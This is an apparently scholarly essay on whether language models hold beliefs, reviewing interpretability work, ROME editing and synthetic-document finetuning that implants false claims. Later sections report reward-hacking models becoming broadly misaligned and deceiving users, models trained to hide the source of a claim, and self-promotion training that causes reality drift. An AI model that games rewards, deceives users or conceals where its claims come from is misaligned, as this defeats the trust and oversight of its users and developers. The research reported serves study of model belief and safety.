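If minimalism is right, the lack of a separate place for "fire is hot" in a model's weights would not be evidence that the model lacks the belief. But anyone who says a belief can be spread across the weights must still explain what makes it that belief and not another. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that networks might contain a hidden system of separate states and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought critics had to show that such a system was likely. Interpretability researchers have since looked for one in much larger networks.

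### Many features in few neurons

Researchers call the storage of more features than there are neurons superposition. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe the standard picture, in which an activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, with length 1, and $a_i$ measures how strongly the feature is present. There can be more features than neurons if the directions are nearly at right angles and only a few features are active at a time. The dot product of $x$ with $v_i$ then gives roughly $a_i$.

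Suppose a model has two neurons and three features: "fire" at (1, 0), "hot" at (−0.5, 0.87) and "ice" at (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three, so it has no single meaning. The table shows the dot products for different combinations.

| Active features | Activations | "fire" | "hot" | "ice" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fire | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| hot | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
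| fire, hot | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| fire, hot, ice | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If negative values count as zero, the dot products identify the active features when there are one or two. When all three are active, the features cancel out and the information is lost.

In a real model, researchers do not know the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that they train to find them. Its first layer turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $f$, and its second layer tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

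$$f = \varphi(W_1 h + b_1), \qquad \hat{h} = W_2 f + b_2$$

Training makes $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible while keeping nearly all the numbers in $f$ at zero. One version keeps only the largest few and sets the rest to zero. Each number in $f$ stands for a candidate feature, whose direction is a column of $W_2$.

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to the company's chatbot Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million units, of which around 100 were active at a time. Chalmers reports that just under half of the units seemed to have a recognisable meaning, although Claude itself interpreted them. One unit responded to text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified it, Claude kept talking about the bridge.

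This result weakens the 1990 argument. Single neurons in Claude, like the hidden units of Network A, may have no clear meaning, but some directions across those neurons have a meaning and affect what the model writes. So shared neurons do not rule out separate, meaningful states. Continuous vectors can also contain separate items that a later layer can read out one by one, so the same point applies to a worry in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024), which contrasts the continuous vectors of language models with discrete propositional units.

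The features do not match concepts one to one. The bridge feature also responded to other bridges, and the autoencoder had features for only a little over half of London's boroughs. Researchers still disagree about how well sparse autoencoders work. Because features occur in activations, Ramsey and colleagues could also repeat their objection that activations do not last.

### Taking weights apart

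To answer that objection, researchers would have to find separate parts in the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, try to do this for a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They split each table of weights $W$ into a sum of simple parts:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each part measures how far the input points along $v_c$ and adds that multiple of $u_c$ to the output. There can be more parts than the table has rows or columns, so a part doesn't have to correspond to any single neuron.

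Infinitely many sums would give the same table, so the method looks for one in which each input needs as few parts as possible. Removing the other parts should leave the model's output almost unchanged. During training, an adversarial procedure tests this by removing them in the combinations that change the output most. A decomposition that passes has parts that matter only on some occasions, like Clouseau's beliefs.

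Bushnaq and colleagues found parts of the weights with recognisable roles and traced how these parts work together to select a gendered pronoun and to close a bracket. They also edited by hand one part that predicts emotions, and the model changed as they expected.

This makes a hidden system of separate states more plausible than it was in 1990. But choosing a pronoun is a skill, and a model with separate parts for grammar may not have a separate part for each fact. The model is also tiny by current standards, and the researchers note that it is a philosophical question whether networks of realistic size have "ground truth" mechanisms to find.

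### From concepts to propositions

Even a perfect list of active features would not show which concepts go together. The sentences "The fire is hot and the ice is cold" and "The fire is cold and the ice is hot" activate the same four concepts, and adding up their directions gives the same vector both times. A network has to record how the concepts are combined to represent either sentence. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a duck sitting on a capybara and a capybara sitting on a duck. Researchers call this the binding problem, and in 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made it part of an argument that neural networks cannot explain thought.

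A network can solve the problem by changing each vector according to its role before adding. One such scheme, a tensor product representation, gives every role a vector $r_i$ and every item that fills a role a vector $f_i$, and stores the table

$$\sum_i f_i r_i^{\top}$$

Suppose the fillers are "hot" = (1, 0) and "cold" = (0, 1), and the roles are "temperature of the fire" = (1, 0) and "temperature of the ice" = (0, 1). The two sentences now give different tables:

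$$\text{hot fire, cold ice: } \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{cold fire, hot ice: } \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying either table by the role vector for the fire gives back the fire's temperature, which is "hot" (1, 0) for the first table and "cold" (0, 1) for the second.

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) tested whether real models do something like this. They gave three language models with 8 to 20 billion weights sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". They then fitted a formula of this kind to the activations at the full stop, with subject, verb and object as the roles. The formula accounted for more than 60% of the variation in each model's activations.

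Zhang and McCoy also tested whether the structure affects what a model writes. In the prompt "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", the next word should be "actor". Replacing certain activations with those from the same prompt about a linguist makes the model write "linguist" instead. Zhang and McCoy used their formula to calculate the difference between "linguist as subject" and "actor as subject", then used that difference in place of the real activations. The effects were almost identical across layers and positions.

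Two results count against the possibility that a network could produce the same effects with a separate, unrelated direction for each combination of word and role, such as "linguist as subject" or "linguist as object". Zhang and McCoy built probes for different roles from one shared set of word vectors that worked about as well as probes trained separately. In an exploratory test, the formula also extended to combinations of word and role that it had not been fitted to. However, all the sentences had the same simple form, and the researchers chose the roles themselves.

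The shared word vectors are also relevant to an argument by the philosopher Martin Davies, which Egan discusses. Davies held that having a concept requires one internal state that has the same function in every thought involving that concept. Older networks seemed to lack such a state, because their patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a jar differed. But if both patterns contain the same filler bound to different roles, there may be a common state after all.

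Binding could also mislead researchers who look for features one at a time. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that a sparse autoencoder might find several "echo" features for the same concept, one for each role, with no sign that they belong together. A direction that predicts some property well might then steer the model poorly, because the model uses a different echo to choose its next word. They have not demonstrated this in a real network.

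#### Tags for facts in the prompt

Models also have to bind facts across a longer text. If a prompt says Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in France, the model has to track who lives where. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), by Feng and Steinhardt, proposes that models attach an abstract tag, or binding ID, to each member of a pair, so that "Greg" and "Italy" share one tag and "Anna" and "France" share another. Swapping the activations for the two countries did not swap the answers, which suggests the model matches tags instead of relying on position in the text.

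Later work complicates this account. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that activations also encode the order of items, and that this order affects binding. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models and found that retrieval by order works well near the beginning and end of a list but is unreliable in the middle. There the models rely more on two other mechanisms, one that uses the item's partner and one that points directly to the item.

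All these studies concern facts stated in the prompt. "Fire is hot" is usually not in the prompt, so the model has to recall it from its weights. According to the standard account of recall, early layers add "hot" to the vector at the position of "fire". This partly binds the attribute to its subject, since the position shows what the attribute belongs to. But the same layers also add loosely related words, so the presence of "hot" there is not enough to represent the claim that fire is hot.

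Binding the concepts "fire" and "hot" does not produce belief either. A model has to bind them whether it reads "fire is hot" in a physics textbook, "suppose that fire is hot", or "it is a myth that fire is hot".

### Logging a model's thoughts

Chalmers calls for propositional interpretability, which would explain AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions. His long-term aim, which he calls thought logging, is a program that takes the computational facts about a system and lists its beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. In his example, the log of a chess program records the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move. A fuller log would also record the system's reasons for each attitude.

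Having one belief arguably means having endless others, so no log could list them all. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only active attitudes, or the most important ones.

Each existing method provides part of what a log would need. Sparse autoencoders can find concepts nobody thought to look for, but they mostly find concepts rather than whole propositions. Probes can find propositions, but usually only those a researcher has chosen in advance. A model's written reasoning already consists of sentences, but it is often an incomplete or false account of what happens inside the model.

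The closest thing so far to a log of a model's thoughts may be a 2024 method by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt. One probe finds names in the activations, another finds countries, and a third checks which names and countries share a tag. Together the probes can produce "Greg lives in Italy" without a separate probe for that sentence. The method works for small invented worlds in which the researchers know all the facts, and it does not distinguish believing from supposing.

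*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, raises a deeper problem, which is that incompatible interpretations of a system may fit all the evidence equally well. The philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson thought this could happen when interpreting a person. A robot that moves a letter into a flame may believe that fire burns paper and want to destroy the letter, or believe that fire preserves paper and want to keep it. If the facts about the system never settle such choices, there is no single correct log, and a log's contents will depend partly on who designs it.

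Evidence from inside the system can rule out many interpretations. If the robot's activations for "burns paper" also lead it to keep documents away from candles, the second interpretation becomes hard to maintain. According to the objection, more than one interpretation could still fit after researchers have considered everything inside the system, and interpretability research has not shown otherwise. How much this matters depends on how the remaining interpretations differ. Two logs that lead to the same predictions about everything the system would do may be equally useful for predicting it, but one could include an intention to deceive someone that the other lacks.

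### Beliefs without an entry

A thought log could also list too much. In an anecdote by Daniel Dennett, a programmer says of a rival's chess program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes several ways a program could bring its queen out early without representing that goal.

The pattern of early queen moves could come from the order in which the program considers its pieces. Suppose it starts with the least valuable and moves on to others only if it finds no good move. If it scores moves by how aggressive they are, few opening moves will score well, and it will reach the queen too soon. The pattern could also depend on the opponents. If good players regularly break up the program's attack on the centre, it may have to bring out the queen to protect its knights.

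The program might even contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins argues that this still would not be a belief, because the program only carries out the instruction, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. The program does represent where the pieces are. It can use this information as a premise in its reasoning, and it updates it after each move.

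A feed-forward cell that raises the score of "hot" whenever it detects "fire" looks like an instruction that the model carries out. By Cummins's standard, the weights alone would not amount to a belief that fire is hot. The model would also have to produce a representation that it can revise in light of evidence and use as a premise for different conclusions, such as that a pan will heat up and that a snowman will melt.

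Many ordinary beliefs would not be stored separately either. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Cynthia, who has four bottles of Lucky Lager in her refrigerator door. If her beliefs about them can vary in nine ways, such as location, price, brand and number, with ten values for each, she has a billion closely related beliefs. Storing even 1% of them separately would take ten million entries for the beer alone.

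The usual reply is that Cynthia stores only a few core beliefs and tacitly believes whatever she can quickly derive from them. Schwitzgebel objects that this counts too many things as beliefs. Someone who knows that a number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 3 can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, but probably did not believe this beforehand. He also doubts that anyone could find out which of Cynthia's beliefs are core. Timing her answers, for instance, would not cleanly separate the time she spends on inference from the time she spends understanding the question.

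Researchers have better access to a neural network than to Cynthia, because they can control its training data and examine its weights. Ramsey and colleagues trained Network A on "Cats have fur" but not on "Cats have legs", and it correctly judged both sentences true. It produced each answer in a single pass through the same weights, without deriving the second from the first in a separate step. This counts against calling "Cats have fur" a core belief and "Cats have legs" a tacit one, despite the difference in training.

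The geometric memory that Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe has the same property. In the kettle example, learning the links from fire to kettle and from kettle to water also brings the representations of fire and water closer together. The model can retrieve the link between fire and water in the same way as the two it learned, so its core beliefs may differ from its tacit ones only in their training history.

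## Changing a stored fact and testing how far the change spreads

Someone who became convinced that fire is cold would have to change her mind about much else, including how to treat a burn and how to boil water at a campsite. If a language model believes that fire is hot, replacing this belief should change its other answers too. Researchers can test this by implanting a false claim in a model and checking which answers change.

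### What "fire is cold" should change

| Type of test | Prompt | Answer from a model that believes fire is cold |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | What does a flame feel like? | Cold |
| Direct question | Which is warmer, a candle flame or the air around it? | The air |
| Inference (burns) | What happens to a hand held in a campfire? | It gets frostbite |
| Inference (cooking) | How can campers boil water without electricity? | With a solar cooker, say, but not over a fire |
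| Inference (thermometers) | What does a thermometer do in a candle flame? | Its reading falls |
| Inference (fire brigades) | What should firefighters' clothing protect them from? | Extreme cold |
| Challenge | People have cooked over fires for thousands of years. Are you sure? | It keeps the claim and tries to explain the cooking |
| Challenge | Find the error in "A flame chills whatever it touches". | It finds none |

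A model can answer the direct questions by repeating one memorised sentence. The inference questions don't include the claim, so the model has to use it to work out the answer. The challenges give the model a reason to drop the claim. The model's answers to other questions, such as whether ice is cold or which country Paris is in, should not change.

The claim that fire is cold does not determine every answer. Cold fire might still cook food through some unknown chemical reaction, so a campfire could still be useful for making dinner. A researcher therefore has to describe the imagined world in some detail before grading the answers.

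The challenges are harder to grade because a belief should yield to good evidence, such as the fact that people have cooked over fires for thousands of years. A fair standard is whether the model defends the implanted claim about as firmly as what it learned in ordinary training.

### Rewriting one fact with ROME

Knowledge editing changes a fact stored in a model by directly altering selected weights. The best-known early method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues published in 2022 together with causal tracing. ROME treats the second table of weights in a feed-forward layer, $W$, as a memory that turns a key $k$ into a value $Wk$. The key here is the whole list of match strengths that the first half of the layer produces.

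To make "fire" lead to "cold", ROME would take three steps:

1. Find the key for "fire". The program runs the model on about 50 short random texts that end in "fire", records the match strengths at that word in one chosen layer, and averages them. The result is $k_*$.
2. Find a value that produces "cold". The program searches for a vector $v_*$ that makes the model complete "Fire is" with "cold" when it replaces the layer's output at "fire". The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "Fire is a", so that fire otherwise stays the same kind of thing.
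3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ now produces $v_*$, with as little effect as possible on other stored pairs:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The table $C$ describes which keys the layer usually receives, and the researchers estimate it from Wikipedia text. The change to $W$ is a rank-one matrix, which means it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

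In the tiny feed-forward layer described earlier, "fire" produces the match strengths (2, 0) and "ice" produces (0, 2). The row of $W$ that sets the score of "hot" is (1.5, −1.5), so "hot" gets 3 after "fire" and −3 after "ice", while "cold" always gets 0. To reverse the answer for fire, the layer has to give "hot" −3 instead of 3. If these two keys are the only ones, the formula changes the row to (−1.5, −1.5). "Hot" now gets −3 after "fire" and still gets −3 after "ice".

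On a standard test with 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after a ROME edit. On a harder test with false claims, the edits also changed the model's answers to reworded prompts and left its answers about similar subjects mostly unchanged.

But a reworded prompt is still a direct question about the edited fact. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tested whether edits also changed the facts that depend on the edited one, and found that prominent editing methods often failed to change them. A model with such an edit might say that fire is cold but still recommend cool running water for a campfire burn.

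The design of ROME makes this failure unsurprising. The edit works when the model produces a key close to the one for "fire". A question about a thermometer above a gas burner may produce quite different keys, and then the edit barely changes the layer's output. The edit also works in only one direction, like the link from "fire" to "hot" in the tiny layer.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. But Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that a fact is not necessarily easiest to change where the model stores it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J could reproduce, traced each one through the model's feed-forward layers, and edited it at several layers.

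At layer 6, where ROME edits are usually made in this model, edits were slightly less successful when tracing effects were stronger (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this by only 0.1 percentage points. Tracing located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits in layers 4 to 9 could still change them.

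ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to predict. But the researchers found the same lack of connection between tracing results and editing success with other editing methods, models and measures of success. In an editing task they designed to closely resemble causal tracing, tracing did help predict success, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better.

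A successful edit at layer 6 is poor evidence that layer 6 stored the original fact, because the edit may only add enough "cold" to outweigh the "hot" that other layers supply. The original link between fire and "hot" could remain in the weights, and the model could still use it to answer questions that don't trigger the edit.

### Training on documents from another world

Synthetic document finetuning doesn't require researchers to choose which weights to edit, because training can adjust weights throughout the model. Researchers have a language model write thousands of documents that assume a false claim is true, then train the target model on them much as they would on ordinary web pages. For "fire is cold", the documents might include a recipe that chills custard over a candle and a fire brigade's guide to frostbite.

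Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this method with two others, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B, an open chat model with 70 billion weights. They started each claim from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. They implanted it in three ways:

- For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions, and the researchers used the most effective one.
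- For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, a newer relative of ROME, after splitting the description into single-sentence facts.
- For document finetuning, they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Generating the documents for one claim usually cost about $80.

They tested 24 false claims in four groups:

| Group | Example | What the model already knows |
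|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
| Subtle falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts it |
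| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

"Fire is cold" would be an egregious falsehood.

### Three measures of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as how closely an implanted claim resembles what the model learned in ordinary training. They measure how far the claim generalises, how well it withstands challenges, and whether the model's activations represent it like a true statement.

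To test generalisation, the researchers gave the model practical tasks, questions about consequences, and rough numerical estimates. One false claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For this claim, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Claude then judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. The researchers left out ambiguous answers, so the scores may overstate how often a claim had any effect.

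The challenges included a warning that the model had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find errors in a text that supported the claim. In a third, Claude argued against the claim for four turns of conversation.

For the internal measure, the researchers trained ordinary truth probes on unrelated facts. They counted a claim as implanted if a probe classified the false version as true and the real version as false.

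| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, consequences and estimates | Model usually uses the claim | Mostly fails | Model usually uses the claim |
| Self-scrutiny and debate | Model often abandons the claim | Mostly fails | Model keeps most claims, but not some egregious ones |
| Ordinary truth probes | Most claims look true | Weak results | Most claims look true, but not the most egregious |

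AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a claim without producing a coherent account of it, and adding rewordings of each fact did not reliably help. After document finetuning, models often produced counterarguments and cited details from the invented world. Finetuning on English documents also changed answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, as a real change of belief should.

Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and let it use up to about 1,200 tokens. It started on one side of the question and finished on the other in at most 10% of cases. This could mean that the claims were deeply embedded, but the researchers also suggest that models may not have learned to question their own beliefs while reasoning.

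When claims were introduced by prompting, the truth probes classified most of them as true, yet the model often stopped affirming them under pressure. A probe may therefore detect what a model is treating as true for the moment, so a probe result alone does not establish a lasting belief.

#### A harder test for probes

An ordinary probe might classify an implanted claim as true even if the claim differs from genuine knowledge. To check for such a difference, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics, with the implanted falsehoods labeled "false", and tested it on the remaining one.

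These probes recognised most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed all the invented events dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated earlier. The researchers found no single direction that separated those claims from true statements.

A detectable difference does not prove that the model disbelieves the implanted claims. One of these probes partly relied on features for hypothetical situations, which suggests the model may represent some implanted claims as suppositions. But the probe also relied on features for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may have picked up a trace of their writing style.

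### Which claims resist implanting

Egregiously false claims were the hardest to implant and gave the least consistent results. After training on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity, the model used the law to solve physics problems, but it correctly identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

The lower the probability the unedited model assigned to the false answer on multiple-choice questions, the less successful the implanting tended to be, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most measures. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility, which it gave when asked, predicted success less well. It took 2,000 to 10,000 documents to implant the more plausible claims, whereas adding more documents continued to help with egregious ones.

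For direct questions, training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents, but it worked much less well for inferring consequences and making estimates. This agrees with the earlier experiments on invented biographies, in which models had to be trained on varied wordings of a fact before they could use it.

The apparent quality of the evidence mattered little. It made no clear difference whether the documents cited real experts, invented experts or none. When every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, training became less effective only for the egregious claims. The model could identify such documents as false when asked directly, but training on them still changed its answers.

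This resembles the way associations form, since repetition alone strengthens them, whatever the source. A reader who knew that a document was a hoax would not normally believe it. But training adjusts the weights without the model first assessing the text, so it may be more like altering someone's memory than giving them evidence.

The framing of the training text can still affect what a model learns. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on conversations with instructions to pretend that a false claim was true. After they removed those instructions, the model no longer endorsed the claim. Training can thus keep pretence separate from sincere answers, which helps explain how a model can learn from fairy tales without concluding that fire is cold.

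### Effects on neighbouring beliefs

A successful edit should change related beliefs in the right direction. In probe readings from two smaller Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, this happened unevenly. Documents with wrong baking instructions raised the reading for the target claim from 0.27 to 0.80 in the 3-billion model and from 0.09 to 0.47 in the 8-billion model. Readings for related claims that should have become more likely rose by 0.27 on average in the 3-billion model but fell by 0.02 in the 8-billion model. For another false claim, that the results of calculations depend on where one is, readings for related claims rose in both models.

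Among the related claims, readings near 0 or 1 moved more than readings near the middle. This is compatible with the resistance of egregious claims, because a claim that starts near 0 has more room to rise and can still end up lower than one that started at 0.5. Training also narrowed the gap between plainly true and plainly false statements, which by itself would pull extreme readings towards the middle. But among unrelated claims, extreme readings did not move more than middle ones, so the narrowing probably doesn't fully explain the pattern.

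Other experiments found less spread than Slocum and colleagues did. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The training changed the sentiment of answers to closely related questions, but not answers to loosely related ones or performance on practical tasks. These topics involve value judgements, and a model can accept new facts about factory farming without having to change its behaviour in any particular way.

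#### When the change spreads too far

In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found that document finetuning can also change beliefs it should not affect. They trained Qwen3-14B on documents designed to give it unusual behaviours, such as promoting itself. Afterwards, the model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. The researchers call this loss of the distinction between fact and fiction "reality drift".

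Their remedy, grafting, uses two versions of the same model. One has had only its original training on text, and the other has had the later training that turns it into a chatbot. The researchers train the first version on the documents, record how its weights change, and add that change to the second:

$$\theta_{\text{grafted}} = \theta_{\text{chat}} + \Delta_{\text{documents}}$$

With grafting, the probability assigned to Harry Potter being real was 25%. In a separate test with five false claims, grafting implanted the claims slightly less strongly than the usual method (82 against 93 out of 100) but avoided 73% of the drift for made-up entities. Putting the same tag before every training document, without training the model to produce the tag, also greatly reduced the drift. Slocum and colleagues had already used such a tag.

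The drift makes it harder to judge how deep an implanted belief is, because a model that has become more willing to treat anything in its training documents as real may pass many tests of the implanted claim even though its other beliefs have changed too. The common-sense view behind the 1990 argument about neural networks is that one belief should be changeable alone. Grafting comes closer to doing that, although a one-in-four chance that Harry Potter is real is still a large side effect.

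### Endorsing a claim without learning from it as expected

Beliefs also affect what people learn from new experience. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave elsewhere, for example by deceiving users. Earlier work found that telling a model during training that reward hacking is acceptable can prevent this wider misbehaviour.

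Jose and Stastny tried to put the same idea into a model's weights beforehand. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then endorsed this view when asked directly, in related tasks and in debates. Next, they trained it on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, on which hacking earned rewards.

The model still became broadly misaligned. Its average misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs of a model that had never seen the documents. The idea did prevent the misbehaviour when it was stated in the prompt during training, but not when training on the documents had put it in the weights.

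In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model on about 19,000 documents claiming that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences, a link that the original model did not have. After this model learned to hack, it judged actions this way much more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that document finetuning can add a new association but does not easily override an old one, such as the link between hacking and bad behaviour.

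Another possible explanation is that the model had a stored belief about reward hacking that was not active while it solved programming problems. A sentence in the prompt is present in every training example, whereas a stored claim has an effect only if the model recalls it. The study used only one model and one set of training problems, so it cannot settle this. It does show that a model can endorse a claim in many kinds of test and still not learn from experience in the way one would expect from that claim.

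### Beliefs supplied in a prompt

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model to accept whatever claim appeared in a marked part of its instructions. They trained it on documents about thousands of false claims, putting the matching claim before each document. Then they gave it claims that were not in its training data, such as the claim that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas.

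An answer counted as a success only if the model acted on the claim and did not mention that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. The trained model also used new claims when making estimates and answering questions about consequences, often nearly as well as models trained on documents about one claim. But it gave up its claims more easily under pressure, and it again did poorly on egregious claims.

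The researchers also translated the model's middle-layer activations into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much less often than in the original model, so there was little sign that the trained model was treating the claim as false without saying so. But in a later stage, they rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt. They note that this could teach it to hide the source of a claim without making it believe the claim more deeply.

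This model has no lasting belief about Canada's capital, because the claim disappears with the prompt, but it can draw conclusions from the claim while the prompt is there. In philosophers' terms, the model may have something close to an active belief without a stored one, or it may be pretending very thoroughly. These two possibilities are hard to distinguish by testing within a single conversation.

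### What edits reveal about ordinary facts

ROME's failures don't show that models have no beliefs. If all answers about burns, cooking and thermometers drew on one record of "fire is hot", rewriting that record should change them all. When they don't change, there may be no such record, and the model may answer each question from separate associations. But the edit may also have left the original record in place and overridden it only in prompts that mention fire. This second possibility is hard to dismiss because edits can work far from where tracing locates a fact.

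The successes of document finetuning are ambiguous too. The documents describe many consequences of a false claim as well as the claim itself, so a model could learn some of those consequences directly. A fair test of inference would remove every passage that comes close to the test question. Ordinary training text also includes consequences, since people write about burns and oven gloves as well as stating that fire is hot. Document finetuning therefore shows that varied text can produce a state that functions in many ways like a belief, but it doesn't show how much the model inferred beyond what the text stated.

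Egregiously false claims are hard to implant, and this result is easier to interpret. Texts about cooking, burns and weather all support "fire is hot", so a few thousand documents saying fire is cold would have to compete with a great deal of earlier training. If "fire is cold" proved as hard to implant as an inverse cube law of gravity, that would suggest that "fire is hot" is connected to many other things the model has learned.

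One might reply that people's beliefs are unevenly integrated too. Someone who knows that her friend has moved may still drive to the old address. A student may use a law of physics correctly in an exam and forget it when catching a ball. If people still have beliefs despite such lapses, a few missed inferences don't show that models lack them.

This reply works against anyone who demands perfect consistency, but some inconsistencies still matter more than others. The driver will usually turn round once she remembers the move, and she will send the next birthday card to the new address. The model that used inverse cube gravity in one answer and rejected it in another never had both answers in the same conversation, where it might have noticed the conflict. Researchers could show it both answers and check whether it settles on one law and applies it to new problems. They could also teach people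 and models the same false claim about Roman concrete and compare how far it spreads in each.

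## Whether one belief explains a model's answers and choices

A person's belief that fire is hot explains both what she says about fire and what she does near it. If a language model has beliefs in this sense, an observer should be able to infer from some of its answers what it believes and how strongly, and then predict its other answers and choices.

### From next-token probability to credence

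Suppose that after "Fire is", a model gives "a" a probability of 0.30, "hot" 0.15 and "dangerous" 0.05. Only one of these words can come next, but fire can be hot, dangerous and a chemical reaction at once, so the 0.15 for "hot" does not mean that the model thinks fire is probably not hot.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a way to derive a credence, or degree of belief, from such probabilities, which they call the Minimal Assent Connection. A researcher asks the model "Is it the case that fire is hot?" and adds up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, such as "yes", "yeah" and "indeed". The total is $as(p)$, and the matching total for "no" and other ways of dissenting is $ds(p)$. The model's credence in the proposition $p$ is then

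$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

If a model assents to "fire is hot" with probability 0.72, dissents with probability 0.18 and gives some other reply with probability 0.10, its credence is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.8. This calculation leaves out replies that avoid the question. Hofweber and colleagues also leave out replies that state how confident the model is, such as "I am quite sure that fire is hot". A model's stated confidence should match its credence, and researchers can check this only if they measure the two separately.

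Credences should also be consistent with each other. For example, $cr(p)$ should equal $1 - cr(\text{not } p)$. Suppose the same model, asked whether fire is *not* hot, assents with probability 0.36 and dissents with probability 0.54. Its credence that fire is not hot is then 0.4. Added to its credence of 0.8 that fire is hot, this gives 1.2 instead of the required 1.

The usual argument for the rule uses the Brier score, which counts true as 1 and false as 0 and adds up the squared differences between credences and those values, so lower scores are better.

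| Credence in "hot" and "not hot" | Score if fire is hot | Score if fire is not hot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The coherent pair scores better whether or not fire is hot. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proved that for any credences that break the laws of probability, some coherent set of credences scores better whatever is true.

The argument applies only to a system that aims at truth. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text has no such aim. If its training text often contradicts itself, a good predictor may give both a claim and its negation a credence above 0.5. Later training can introduce the aim by rewarding truthful answers, but raters can reward only what they believe to be true. It is therefore hard to tell whether a chatbot that breaks the rule is being irrational or reproducing contradictions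 from its original training text.

The formula measures only "revealed belief", so it would give the wrong credence for a model that had learned to lie. It also relies on one kind of question, and a model could answer "yes" to such questions but still make choices as if fire were cold.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single degree of belief can account for a model's answers to many different prompts. They used 500 cases from each of three domains:

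- In medicine, the model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease from details such as age, weight and diabetes.
- In Werewolf, a party game with hidden roles, it read a transcript and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf.
- In social science, it read about a survey experiment and judged which of two groups would have the higher average result.

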